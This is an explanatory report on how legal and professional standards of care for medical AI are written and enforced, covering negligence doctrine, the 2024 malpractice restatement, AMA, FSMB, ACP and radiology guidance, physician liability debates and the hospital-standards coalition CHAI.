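# How professional standards of care for AI use are written and by whom

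## What is a standard of care, and how does a document become one?

A standard of care is the level of care that the law or a profession expects of people doing a particular kind of work. Courts and disciplinary bodies judge conduct against it after someone comes to harm or complains. Doctors, hospitals and engineers have long worked under such standards. Now that AI systems read scans, recommend treatments and write software, medical societies, hospital accreditors, engineering bodies and the AI companies themselves are writing down how people should check, supervise and release those systems. Most of these documents begin as voluntary advice, but people can later lose a licence, a lawsuit or a contract for not following some of them.

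Suppose a patient called Ella has ovarian cancer. Her doctor consults the AI system that the hospital routinely uses, and it recommends a chemotherapy dose outside standard care. The doctor accepts the suggestion, the dose makes Ella worse, and she sues. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) used this fictional case in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* to find out how people judge the doctor. A real court would have to decide what the doctor should have done with the suggestion.

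To win a claim of negligence, the ordinary legal claim for careless injury, Ella has to prove four things: the doctor owed her a duty of care, as all doctors owe their patients; the doctor breached that duty by falling below the standard of care; the breach caused her injury, which a doctor who met the standard would have prevented; and she suffered actual harm. The researchers told their participants to take causation as settled, which left only breach, the question that written guidance can help to decide.

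In the United States, a lay jury usually decides whether there was a breach, after hearing each side's hired experts. German judges rely on a court-appointed independent expert. Tacconelli and colleagues therefore surveyed 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, randomly giving each person one of four versions of the story. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, the Americans gave the doctor who accepted the AI's unusual dose 5.16 and the doctor who refused it 5.03, which are statistically equivalent scores. When the AI suggested the standard dose, accepting it scored 5.45 and refusing it 4.74. Both German groups also saw no meaningful difference between accepting and refusing the unusual dose, and rated the doctor who refused the standard dose lower. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had found the same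 pattern among American adults. All these participants answered online without hearing expert witnesses, so the scores are better evidence of jurors' first instincts than of verdicts.

### Custom and reasonable care

Ella's doctor might answer that colleagues would have done the same. This appeals to custom, which is what most members of a profession or industry do. Ella's lawyer would appeal to reasonable care, which is what a prudent person would do given the risks and costs, whether or not it is customary.

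The leading American case on the gap between customary practice and the legal standard of care concerns two tugboats, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*. In March 1928 each was towing three coal barges north along the Atlantic coast when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each lost the last barge in its string. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had already taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of the morning forecast. The two tugs had only their masters' private radio sets, which did not work. One company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios, while the rest left it to their crews.

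In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, held the tugs liable all the same. A good radio set cost little, was reasonably reliable, and would have picked up the evening forecast, which predicted worse weather than the morning's. Hand reasoned that common practice is usually prudent, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, so courts must ultimately decide what care requires. He did not strictly need so broad a principle, because some tugs had radios and some did not, which meant there was no settled custom to overrule. The broad principle lasted nonetheless. In 2023 a federal court in Wisconsin cited it in a suit against the machinery maker Caterpillar, alongside an earlier ruling that even formal industry standards do not settle a negligence claim. Following custom still helps a defendant, but under the general American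 restatement of tort law, which Open Casebook's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence* quotes, it is only evidence of care.

### The Hand formula

Fifteen years after the tugboat case Hand put reasonable care into algebra. A barge carrying flour had come loose and sunk while the man who should have been minding it was ashore, and in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) the same court had to decide who was careless. In the summary of the case by Casebriefs, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the injury. Someone who skips the precaution is negligent if

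B < P × L

or, in words, if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Many precautions lower a risk without removing it, and then P has to be the drop in the chance of harm.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital could pay $40,000 a year for a second person to check an AI tool's output, which would cut the yearly chance of a $5 million injury from 3% to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $150,000 to $50,000 a year. The check would prevent $100,000 of expected harm for $40,000, so under the formula the hospital would be negligent if it went without. The result depends on how well the check works. If a hurried second reader cut the risk only to 2.5%, the same $40,000 would prevent $25,000 of expected harm, and the hospital would not be negligent under the formula for skipping the check.

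This calculation requires knowing how often the tool is wrong, and that information seems to sway jurors too. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated trials in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged what the radiologist dismissed, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient over the bleed and 78.7% over the cancer, more than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer sided with the patient after seeing data on the system's error rate. That is sensible, because a warning is weaker evidence of danger when the tool often raises false alarms.

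### The medical exception, and a court that refused it

In malpractice suits against doctors, professional custom traditionally set the standard of care, an exception to the rule in the tugboat case. The Supreme Court of Washington declined to apply that exception in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen two ophthalmologists about her contact lenses for years before one of them first measured her eye pressure, in 1968. She was 32, had glaucoma, and had already lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because glaucoma affects about one in 25,000 people in that age group, compared with 2 to 3% of people over 40. The jury found for the doctors, but the Supreme Court reversed and left only damages to be tried. It held the doctors negligent as a matter of law because the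 test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and the blindness was irreversible.

Three of the judges agreed with the result but disliked the reasoning. They thought it illogical to call doctors careless who had taken every precaution their specialty prescribed, and would have preferred to impose liability without fault.

Under the formula, the case looks closer than it does in the majority's opinion. If the lost sight is given an invented value of $1 million, a risk of 1 in 25,000 justifies spending up to $40 per patient. That $40 also has to cover follow-up tests for people who have high eye pressure but turn out not to have glaucoma. The court named no price and argued that the one unlucky patient deserves the same protection as patients over 40. Taken literally, that argument would require any harmless test for any rare disease.

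### The 2024 restatement

Half a century later the American Law Institute, a private body whose members include judges, practising lawyers and legal scholars, proposed a standard between custom and *Helling*. The institute publishes restatements, which set out the rules that courts apply in a field and sometimes adjust them. Its members approved the first restatement on medical malpractice in 2024. Under section 5, a doctor must provide the level of care that similar practitioners would consider competent in a similar situation. What most doctors do is relevant but not decisive.

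Accounts differ on how big a change this is. An article by the physician and lawyer Daniel Aaron and three co-authors, abstracted in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), describes a shift away from strict reliance on custom, with juries able in some cases to override an outdated customary practice. Mark Hall, one of the three law professors who drafted the text, reads it more conservatively (*In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*, 2026). In his view, professionals still set the standard by what they regard as competent, and the tugboat rule does not fully apply to them.

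The two readings differ more in tone than in practice. Aaron conceded in an interview, Medical Economics' *The new standard for medical malpractice* (2025), that a patient would find it very hard to win a case over something every doctor does. Helling would probably lose on either reading, because her own experts accepted the profession's rule. A doctor faces more risk when following a majority practice that a sizeable group of colleagues considers incompetent. The change was also not sudden. According to Peters (2024), who supports the new definition, many states had already dropped the custom rule and others ignored it in practice.

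The restatement is itself a voluntary document that is gaining authority. No legislature passed it, and each state's courts can choose whether to follow it. But by 31 March 2026 the US Supreme Court had cited it in both the majority and dissenting opinions of *Chiles v. Salazar*, as Hunter (2026) notes in *Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d*.

### Evidence without being law

A guideline does not become binding just because a professional society publishes it. It can still help decide a case, because breach is partly a question of fact about what competent practitioners think, and a text that many of them drafted and reviewed is evidence of their views. Such evidence should matter most for new technology. Hall argues that in unprecedented crises, where no established practice exists, reputable guidance may be the best evidence a court has. Ella's doctor is in much the same position.

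A guideline is hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom by people the other side cannot cross-examine, so presenting it to a jury generally requires an exception to the hearsay rule. The usual one is the federal rule on learned treatises, which *A Bridge Too Far* (Stewart and Peck, 2025) describes. A lawyer may read a passage aloud if an expert witness relies on it or answers questions about it, and if an expert or the judge recognises the publication as a reliable authority. The jury does not receive the document as an exhibit.

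Section 6(b) of the restatement allows a jury to find in a doctor's favour because the doctor followed a relevant and authoritative guideline, even without a supporting expert on the standard of care. A patient who shows that the doctor departed from a guideline still needs an expert to testify that the departure was negligent. Hall illustrates this with breast screening. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of experts that the federal health department created, sees no need to screen low-risk women more than once every two years. A doctor who took that advice and missed a cancer can put the recommendation to the jury. A patient whose only evidence is a cancer charity's advice to screen yearly has no case, because medicine often has several acceptable approaches and the patient has to show that the doctor followed none of them.

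Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, prominent lawyers for injured patients, took part in the institute's deliberations. They object that the rule lets doctors use guidelines to defend themselves but doesn't let patients use them against doctors in the same way. They add that many guidelines contain conflicts of interest and that the profession would be setting its own standard. Hall answers that patients can still challenge any guideline, and that experts handpicked by lawyers have the same faults. The reasoning behind the one-sided rule seems sound, but only for guidelines that honestly report competent opinion.

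### Enforcement routes

Litigation is one of six common ways a document comes to have consequences. Courts act only after the fact and only if someone sues, and Bettelheim found that experts agree there are few precedents so far on AI and malpractice. Courts can also use texts written for another purpose. In *Arpin v. United States* (2008), one of Hall's examples, a federal appeals court used a Medicare payment rule to reject the claim that a supervising doctor must always examine a trainee's patient in person. AI developers, as well as doctors, can face negligence claims.

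A licensing board is a public body that grants, suspends and withdraws the right to practise. It can discipline a professional whether or not a patient sues, and it too needs some account of proper care. In *Matter of Won Yi v New York State Bd. for Professional Med. Conduct* (2025), New York's highest court upheld the revocation of a doctor's licence after the board's expert had drawn on clinical guidelines. The guidelines were "one link in the chain" of the expert's reasoning about seven patients (quoted in New York Appellate Digest, 2025) and did not replace the standard itself.

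Accreditation is an outside body's approval of an institution, which often needs that approval to operate or be paid. An accreditor can inspect a hospital before anyone is harmed, so a requirement in its manual may change behaviour more than a court verdict does. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has issued guidance on AI.

A statute can make advice binding by referring to it. Federal law requires health insurers to follow the leading recommendations of the same task force that advises on mammograms, so a panel of clinicians in effect decides what insurers must cover. European law creates a weaker link by presuming that anyone who follows an officially cited technical standard complies with the corresponding law.

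Procurement can enforce a standard through contracts. A hospital system or government department can refuse to buy an AI product unless the vendor meets a named standard, and can cancel the contract or sue if the vendor stops meeting it. This extends the standard to vendors that no licensing board oversees, but only for as long as they want that customer's business.

An insurer can charge more, or decline to cover a claim, when a doctor or company ignores a document that the policy names. The American Medical Association, the country's largest physicians' group, called in November 2026 for laws that would make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance, as Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs' AI angst*. The association also wants legal protection for physicians who use AI products as intended.

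### Presence, influence and capture

Whoever drafts such a document may therefore be drafting the rule that a court or a board later applies to them. Critics often conflate three claims about this situation. Industry presence means that the committee includes people whom an affected firm or profession employs, funds or retains. Industry influence means that those people changed the text. Capture means that the influence of the firms or professionals the rule governs has shifted it away from the public's interest and towards their own.

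An interested group's presence on a board is easy to establish but is weak evidence that the group controls it. New York's statute on its *State board for professional medical conduct* requires at least eighteen physicians on the board, presumably because judging medicine takes medical knowledge. A group can also influence a rule without controlling it. Stewart and Peck represent patients professionally, and by Hall's account the concerns they raised led to substantial revisions of the guideline provision, but it still gives a guideline more weight in a doctor's defence than in a patient's claim.

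A dispute over cervical smear tests shows how hard the last step is. In 1998 two American pathologists' organisations wrote guidelines for experts who testify that a laboratory missed a cancer. Under the guidelines, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the expert's side should mix the patient's slides with others and send them to several reviewers who do not know which are which. Christina Adams sued the company LabCorp over her late diagnosis, and the trial judge excluded her expert for not following that procedure. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2014) rejected the judge's reliance on the guidelines. It found that the organisations had moved from disinterested science "into litigation policy to serve their members' own interests" (quoted in Hall).

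Paxton (2015) reports that many pathologists were stunned, since the stated aim of the guidelines was unbiased review. They had a point, because a reviewer who knows that a patient developed cancer will find the abnormal cells more easily than the technician did during routine work. But the same review procedure also makes it more expensive to sue a pathologist. The profession was clearly present and influential, since it wrote every word of the guidelines. To establish capture, one would also have to show what drafters with nothing at stake would have written, and that patients would have been better off with that version.

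### Constraint on deployment

A standard may change nothing even if nobody has captured it. A constraint on deployment is an observable case in which a standard caused someone to refuse, delay, narrow, withdraw or punish a use or release of AI. An outsider must be able to check the event, such as a hospital switching off a tool, a board disciplining a doctor for trusting one, or a company holding back a model or offering it to fewer customers. Without the standard, the deployment would have gone ahead unchanged. A hospital that drops a product because the vendor went bankrupt therefore does not count. Adopting a policy does not count either, however good the policy is and however many hospitals adopt it, if they keep using the same tools in the same way.

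The test will miss some successes, such as a product that a company never proposed because it knew the rules, but it guards against treating every legal consequence as a restraint on AI. Bettelheim reports that Michael Bernstein, who led the mock-jury research on radiologists, worries that doctors who fear a verdict will order extra scans whenever the software flags something. The threat of liability would then have changed medical practice considerably, but the AI system would still be in use and would have more influence over patients' care than before.

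## How do medical societies and licensing boards write rules for doctors who use AI?

In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), 81% of physicians reported using AI in their work, about double the share in 2023, according to JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*. Several national bodies have written expectations for doctors who use AI. The AMA has adopted policies on AI since 2018. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), whose members are the country's medical licensing boards, issued guidance in 2024. The American College of Physicians (ACP), a society for internal medicine, published an ethics paper in 2026, and the American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a programme for imaging departments. All four are private organisations and cannot suspend a doctor's licence. Their texts have consequences for doctors mainly through courts and state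 boards.

### How the AMA makes policy

The AMA's policies come from its House of Delegates, a body of physicians and medical students from more than 190 state and specialty societies. Trustees, councils and individual members can submit proposals, which go to a reference committee before the delegates vote. An adopted policy commits the association's staff and lobbyists to a position but does not bind doctors, whether or not they are members.

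*Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (Gold, 2026) reprints the AMA's main AI policies with their history. The earliest, H-480.940, came from a 2018 trustees' report. It lists what the AMA will seek to do, such as promoting well-tested tools and exploring liability questions, but gives doctors no instructions. H-480.939 followed in 2019 and deals largely with what evidence insurers should want before they pay for an AI system and who should be liable when one fails. It also states that doctors should not be penalized for declining to use AI while standards of care are changing.

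The most detailed policy, H-480.931, took a year to pass. It began as a set of principles from the Council on Legislation of the American Medical Association (AMA). According to the AMA, several of its business units vetted the principles and its trustees approved them in November 2023. In a fuller report for the delegates' June 2024 meeting, the trustees argued that doctors had to help write policy because national oversight was lagging. MDedge described an intense debate over the report and two related resolutions, one of which would have made "augmented intelligence" the preferred term to stress that the software only assists. The delegates could not agree and postponed the decision until November, when they adopted H-480.931.

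Under the policy, a "qualified human" should, with few exceptions, be able to override an AI system's medical decisions. That person must be a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI. This makes sense for safety because someone who could not have read a scan alone will struggle to notice a bad reading. The definition also excludes all other clinicians from the supervising role.

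The AMA's reprinted policies list the codes of the reports they are based on, but they don't name their drafters or include declarations of interest. The trustees report to delegates on the association's grants, donations and corporate relationships in separate items of the AMA's *Informational Reports* (2026). The AMA asks for more from developers, who should disclose the conflicts of interest of the teams that designed their products, according to policy H-480.931.

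### The 2026 resolutions

For the AMA's annual meeting in June 2026, its Council on Science and Public Health wrote a report on whether AI tools that advise doctors follow the principles of evidence-based medicine. Henry (2026) summarises the findings in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*: nobody has yet established AI's long-term effect on patients' outcomes, the systems' reasoning is often opaque, and generative models still make things up. The delegates responded by telling the AMA to work with specialty societies, regulators and AI developers on standards for how such tools cite and grade evidence.

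Members had sent in bolder ideas that spring. Matthew Gold, a physician, proposed that hospital medical staffs meet weekly, fortnightly or monthly to review the outcomes of every patient whose care had involved an AI recommendation. This would catch problems that no single doctor could see, such as a tool that fails slightly too often in one group of patients. The reviews would take a long time in any hospital that uses AI widely.

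In *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, Tyroch (2026) proposed that the American Medical Association write model laws to bar AI from substituting for a physician in prescribing or managing care. Tyroch cited a pilot project in Utah in which the company Doctronic got permission for its AI to renew prescriptions independently. Tyroch also asked for a law to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from making it possible to license AI "providers".

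Henry reports that in June the delegates told the AMA to lobby for laws requiring autonomous tools to work at the direction of the treating physician, and to study the idea of licensing AI. By November they had a firmer position. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* gives the answer in its title as "Not AI". Patients may well benefit from caution about software that prescribes on its own, and doctors would also keep work that the software might otherwise take from them. A wish to protect patients and a wish to protect doctors' work would both lead to the same text, so the text alone cannot show which motive prevailed.

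### The licensing boards' guidance

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) took more than four years to develop its guidance on AI. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) traces the work to a November 2019 symposium, which the federation held with the law firm McDermott Will and Emery to introduce regulators to industry leaders. A task force then concluded that AI is a tool and that the first guidance should address the duties of doctors who choose to use it. The federation's chair later asked its Ethics and Professionalism Committee to write that guidance, and delegates from the state boards adopted it in April 2024.

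Industry was thus present at the start, and the conclusion benefits it, because calling AI a tool makes the user responsible. But this is weak evidence of influence. State boards have power over the people they license and none over products, so they would probably have reached the same conclusion without the symposium.

The committee had eleven members. Nine came from state boards, and eight of those were doctors. The other two were subject-matter experts: Sara Gerke, a legal scholar, and Eric Eskioğlu, a physician from The Health Management Academy, a membership network for health-system executives. No member listed an AI developer as an affiliation, but the document includes no declarations of financial interest, so readers cannot tell whether any member advised such a company or owned shares in one.

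The committee called its report a summary of expert opinion and proceedings, and the report's four footnotes are consistent with that. They cite a hospital's web page of facts about the brain, an Amazon explainer, a *Harvard Business Review* article and a CNBC story. The last two support a forecast that AI will replace as much as 80% of what doctors do. The weak sourcing matters little where the committee restates old duties, such as keeping accurate records, but it matters more where the guidance makes an empirical claim. The committee expects the risk to patients to rise as a tool's functions come closer to practising medicine, and wants boards to scrutinise doctors more closely as that happens. This is plausible, but the committee supports it with a diagram and no data. An administrative tool that drops an allergy from a patient's record could do more damage than a diagnostic tool that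 every doctor double-checks.

The guidance is fairly strict about the conduct of individual doctors. Ella's doctor, who accepted an unusual chemotherapy dose recommended by an AI system, would have to be ready to explain why. Following AI advice without a reason may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be". This goes further than negligence law, which requires an injury. A doctor who rejects the advice should record why, and the reason should generally be that following it would have fallen below the standard of care.

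The committee did not want to ban "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can trace, because they may still help patients. It expects a doctor who uses one to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the system reached its answer and to explain why following or ignoring that answer meets the standard of care. Doctors already justify their decisions this way in ordinary practice, but even the system's designers may be unable to explain how it reached its answer, so a doctor's interpretation will often be a guess.

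### The physicians' college

The ACP's ethics paper came out in *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 1 September 2026. epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026) describes how it was made. The college's Ethics, Professionalism and Human Rights Committee worked from a narrative review of research, commentaries and other organisations' guidelines. Authors choose which work to discuss in a narrative review, so it is harder to see whether they left out inconvenient studies than in a systematic review, which fixes the search method in advance. The ACP's Board of Governors, several of its councils and some outside experts then read the draft, and its Board of Regents approved it in April 2026. *Annals*, like leading medical journals generally, requires authors to disclose their interests, a safeguard that the AMA's and FSMB's texts lack.

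The committee thought that existing guidance concentrated on how institutions should govern algorithms and neglected what doctors owe individual patients. It held that AI must support the relationship between patient and physician and leave room for the doctor's independent judgement. It also held that doctors must keep up their skills in caring for patients while learning new ones for AI, and must work with hospitals and clinics to find and reduce bias in the algorithms.

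The American College of Physicians (ACP) makes its most original argument about skill. Doctors who lean on AI may lose the ability to do the task themselves, which the committee calls deskilling, and with it the ability to catch the system's errors. The ACP treats this as an ethical problem because patients suffer from it. It would therefore confine autonomous AI to rare, simple, low-risk decisions, always with a way to bring in a clinician. It also warns employers against using the time AI saves to make doctors see more patients. This warning serves the interests of overworked doctors, but doctors are also worse at checking AI when they are rushed.

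The committee advises doctors who distrust a model not to stop using it for patients from groups that its training data cover poorly, because the model would then receive even less data about those patients and perform worse for them. It admits that validated measures of fairness do not exist yet, so doctors have a duty to reduce bias but no agreed way to show that they have done so.

### Radiology, and a British regulator

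Under H-480.931, specialty societies should set the standards for AI in their own fields. The American College of Radiology has gone further than most. In 2024 it launched ARCH-AI, a recognition programme for imaging departments. To be recognised, a department must set up a group to govern its AI, keep an inventory of its algorithms, review them before use, document staff training and monitor performance, partly by taking part in a national registry. An outsider could check most of these requirements much more quickly than a duty to preserve independent judgement. But ARCH-AI began as a voluntary scheme, and departments without recognition could still use the same software.

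The ACR also publishes practice parameters, which describe how radiologists should perform particular kinds of imaging. Members comment on the drafts before the council votes on them. Their standard preamble says they are not meant to establish a legal standard of care. This disclaimer may help a radiologist in court, but an expert witness can still treat the text as evidence of what competent radiologists do.

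In Britain, the same body, the General Medical Council (GMC), keeps the register of doctors, issues their licences and writes their standards. Tribunals can suspend or strike off doctors who fall seriously short of those standards. The GMC consulted the public on the current edition of its core guidance, *Good medical practice*, which took effect in January 2024. Half the seats on its governing council are held by people who are not doctors. The guidance applies to care given with AI as it does to any other care, so doctors who use AI must work within the limits of their competence, keep clear records and give patients the information they need to make decisions.

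The GMC says it uses "must" for a legal or ethical duty that doctors have to meet unless they can justify not doing so. It uses "should" for a duty that may not apply in every situation, or that doctors may be unable to meet because of circumstances outside their control.

### Must and should

Neither the AMA nor the FSMB defines the two words, so readers must infer from each sentence how much discretion it allows. The table gives each American body's position on five points. The ACP's position is taken from a summary by epocrates.

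| | AMA | FSMB | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final responsibility | A qualified physician should generally be able to override the AI; liability should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm | The doctor is ultimately responsible and should answer for any harm | AI must not replace the doctor's independent judgement |
| Telling patients | Should, depending on the risk | Should, and should obtain consent before using the tool | Should lean towards telling |
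| Local testing | Practices should not use systems whose risks they cannot manage | Whoever selects a tool should review it regularly and give doctors its performance reports | Local governance is essential, because federal review is limited |
| Documentation | Use that directly affects care should go in the medical record | The record must show how the doctor used the output | Telling patients does not require documenting every detail of a model |
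| Competence | Training "highly recommended" before using AI in medical records | Doctors should understand a tool's design, training data and outputs | Doctors must maintain old skills and build new ones |

The bodies differ most on what doctors should tell patients about AI. The FSMB wants doctors to get consent before applying an AI tool to a patient's care, which, read literally, would cover software that drafts the visit note. The ACP would start with basics, such as telling patients that a note-taking program is running and how it handles the data. The AMA says that when AI affects a treatment decision, its use should be disclosed "to both physicians and/or patients". That wording may not require telling patients anything, since a hospital that told only the doctor could claim to have complied.

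Drafters often use their firmest language for people they have no authority over. Under AMA policy, developers of autonomous systems "must" accept liability for failures and carry insurance. Hearing Review's *AMA Adopts New Policy for Transparency in AI Tools for Medical Care* reported that the association "mandates" explainable tools and that third parties, rather than developers, should validate them. The AMA cannot impose requirements on software companies itself, but it can ask legislatures to do so.

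The AMA is stricter with insurers than with its members. It wants the AI tools that health plans use to review claims to be audited at least once a year and after any significant change to the model. For doctors who use AI to write medical records, it highly recommends training. The difference is partly fair, because an insurer's tool can deny care to thousands of people who never chose it, while doctors already face malpractice suits and licensing boards. But a wrong diagnosis in an AI-written note can also affect a patient for years.

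The FSMB, whose delegates regulate doctors, was more willing to use strong language about them. Under its guidance, a doctor must be able to explain a diagnosis and treatment options without the AI's help, and failing to apply human judgement to any AI output violates the doctor's professional duties. These two statements come closest to rules a board could enforce.

### How a board could use the guidance

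State boards can adopt, rewrite or ignore the FSMB's guidance, and they discipline doctors under their own state's law. They may not need new rules for the most common kind of AI error. According to the FSMB, state boards based 6% of all their disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019 on inadequate medical records. A doctor who signs an AI-written note without reading it, and so records an examination that never took place, could face the same charge, and the case might be recorded in the statistics as poor record-keeping, with no mention of AI.

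Charges about judgement are harder to prove. The board would need an expert to say what a competent doctor would have done with the AI's advice. The expert could draw on the FSMB's or ACP's text, as the expert in the New York licence case drew on clinical guidelines. The board would also need to know what the system showed the doctor and how reliable it was. The FSMB recommends that developers build tools that boards can audit for this purpose, but boards cannot compel them to. A doctor may therefore have to answer for a system that neither the doctor nor the board can inspect.

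The guidance also leaves open what boards should do about software that treats patients with no doctor involved. It advises boards to review how their state's law defines the practice of medicine, so that they keep oversight of anyone who provides health care, "human or otherwise". A board could use a wider definition to stop unlicensed AI services or to begin licensing them. Tyroch's resolution sought to prevent such licensing.

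### The AMA and doctors' liability

The AMA writes expectations for doctors and also lobbies to limit their liability when AI harms a patient. Its 2019 policy was that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent the harm. According to Medical Economics, the association later promised to keep pressing for physician liability that is "limited" and follows current legal approaches. Under a narrower clause in AMA policy H-480.931, doctors should not be liable for a technology's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality and safety.

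That clause is close to ordinary negligence law, under which people are not liable for dangers they had no reason to suspect. How much it protects doctors depends on how much they are expected to find out, and the FSMB expects them to know about a tool's design and training data. Doctors who know this will often have some reason for concern, and not knowing it already falls short of what the boards expect.

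In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, which can require customers to cover a vendor's losses from a lawsuit, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors who use AI products as intended. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*.

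*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarizes the AMA's argument that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they don't control so much of its development and deployment. A triage system might misjudge how sick someone is before the attending doctor knows the patient exists. Or a system might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results that the doctor cannot check.

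One economic argument is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 hospitals use a triage tool that sometimes reads outdated laboratory results. The developer could fix the fault once for $1 million. If each hospital instead paid $20,000 a year for its doctors to recheck the results, they would spend $10 million a year in total. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to fix the fault.

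The same reasoning is a case against shielding doctors from liability when they can see the error. Ella's doctor could see that the dose was outside standard care, could have looked up the evidence in minutes, and was the only person in a position to do so for that patient. A law that protected every doctor who used a product as intended might cover this case too, and would weaken the incentive to check when checking is easy. The objection is stronger because the AMA also wants AI to work at the direction of the treating physician and insists that only a physician is qualified to override it. It is awkward to claim that much authority over a system while disclaiming responsibility for the results.

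Laws that shield doctors from liability could also leave injured patients with no one to sue. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If a statute had also protected the doctor, the family might have recovered nothing. The AMA's proposals would avoid this by making AI companies liable and requiring them to carry insurance, but legislatures rarely enact everything a lobby proposes. A state that protected doctors without imposing these duties on companies would leave patients worse off than they are now. Hospitals generally agree that developers should be responsible for monitoring their systems, but AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens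 regardless of a product's risk.

Much would also depend on the phrase "as intended", because the developer writes the instructions. A company could state that a physician must verify every output before acting on it. A doctor who then relied on a wrong output would not have used the product as intended, and would lose the protection in the cases the AMA wants it to cover.

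## Who wrote the AI standards for American hospitals?

Hospitals buy many of the AI systems that doctors use and decide how closely to monitor them, so standards for hospitals may matter as much to patients as rules for individual doctors. Two private organisations wrote the most prominent American standards for hospitals. The Joint Commission, founded in 1951, is the country's main hospital accreditor. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a much younger group whose members include health systems and the technology companies that sell to them. The two organisations published joint guidance in September 2025, and the Joint Commission launched a certification programme in June 2026.

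### A coalition of hospitals and technology companies

Brian Anderson, a former family doctor, helped found CHAI in 2021 while working at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the federal government, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. In an early presentation, CHAI listed Mayo Clinic, Duke Health, Johns Hopkins and Stanford Medicine among its founding members, and Google, Microsoft, the software company SAS and the health-services company Optum as industry partners. In March 2024 it relaunched as a nonprofit with Anderson as chief executive. CHAI (2024) named John Halamka, the president of Mayo Clinic's technology arm, as chair of the board.

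Founding health systems including Duke, Mayo, Stanford and Johns Hopkins pledged $1.25 million to CHAI, according to an agreement that Fierce Healthcare obtained. Foundations have also supported the group. One startup told Fierce Healthcare that some startups share revenue with CHAI on undisclosed terms instead of paying a membership fee.

Companies make up most of CHAI's membership and have led much of its detailed work. In slides from January 2026, CHAI reported that 75% of its members call themselves "industry", and that 24% of those are startups. It also had more than 200 health systems and more than 100 professional and patient organisations. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* describes roughly 15 working groups on particular uses of AI, led by researchers from companies such as Amazon, Intel, Oracle and Microsoft. Anderson responds that each company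 gets only one seat in a group and that startups outnumber the technology giants, but these counts don't show who sets the agenda or writes the first draft. Founding partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also had guaranteed seats on an advisory board that reports to the directors.

Vendors probably had the most influence on CHAI's model card, a short form on which a developer describes an AI product to potential buyers. Working groups of vendors and health systems agreed on the minimum a developer should disclose. They settled on general descriptions of the training data and methods, which let companies keep their intellectual property secret. A hospital may need more detail to judge whether a tool will work for its own patients. The participating health systems accepted the compromise, though, and without a common form some vendors might have told them even less.

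Two federal officials sat on the board as non-voting members. Micky Tripathi was the national coordinator for health information technology, and Troy Tazbaz directed the digital health centre at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. In June 2024 Republican lawmakers wrote to the FDA about possible conflicts of interest, and both officials left the board the next month. The FDA said it no longer needed to take part as a non-voting member, according to MedTech Dive. Tripathi cited his new appointment as the health department's chief AI officer. Gizmodo, however, reports that both officials cited conflicts of interest, and the timing suggests that the criticism played a part.

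### The plan to test products

CHAI's most ambitious idea was to test the AI tools themselves. At the end of 2023, its leaders proposed in the medical journal *JAMA* a national network of assurance labs, independent centres that would check whether a tool was accurate, safe and fair before hospitals bought it. Anderson promoted a network of about 30 labs that would reflect the country's geography and demographics.

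Shared testing would avoid a lot of duplicated work. Hospitals rely on state licensing agencies instead of each assessing a doctor's competence from scratch, as Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen point out in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, but no such agency exists for AI.

Hospitals also have a statistical reason to pool the work. Suppose a small hospital sees 20 cases a year of a disease that an AI tool should detect. A good tool that catches 90% of cases would miss two on average, and a poor one that catches 70% would miss six. But in about one year in nine, the poor tool would miss three or fewer by luck, and the hospital would have little reason to suspect it. Bias against a group of patients is even harder to detect, because perhaps only three or four of the 20 belong to that group. A lab with 2,000 cases could easily tell the two tools apart.

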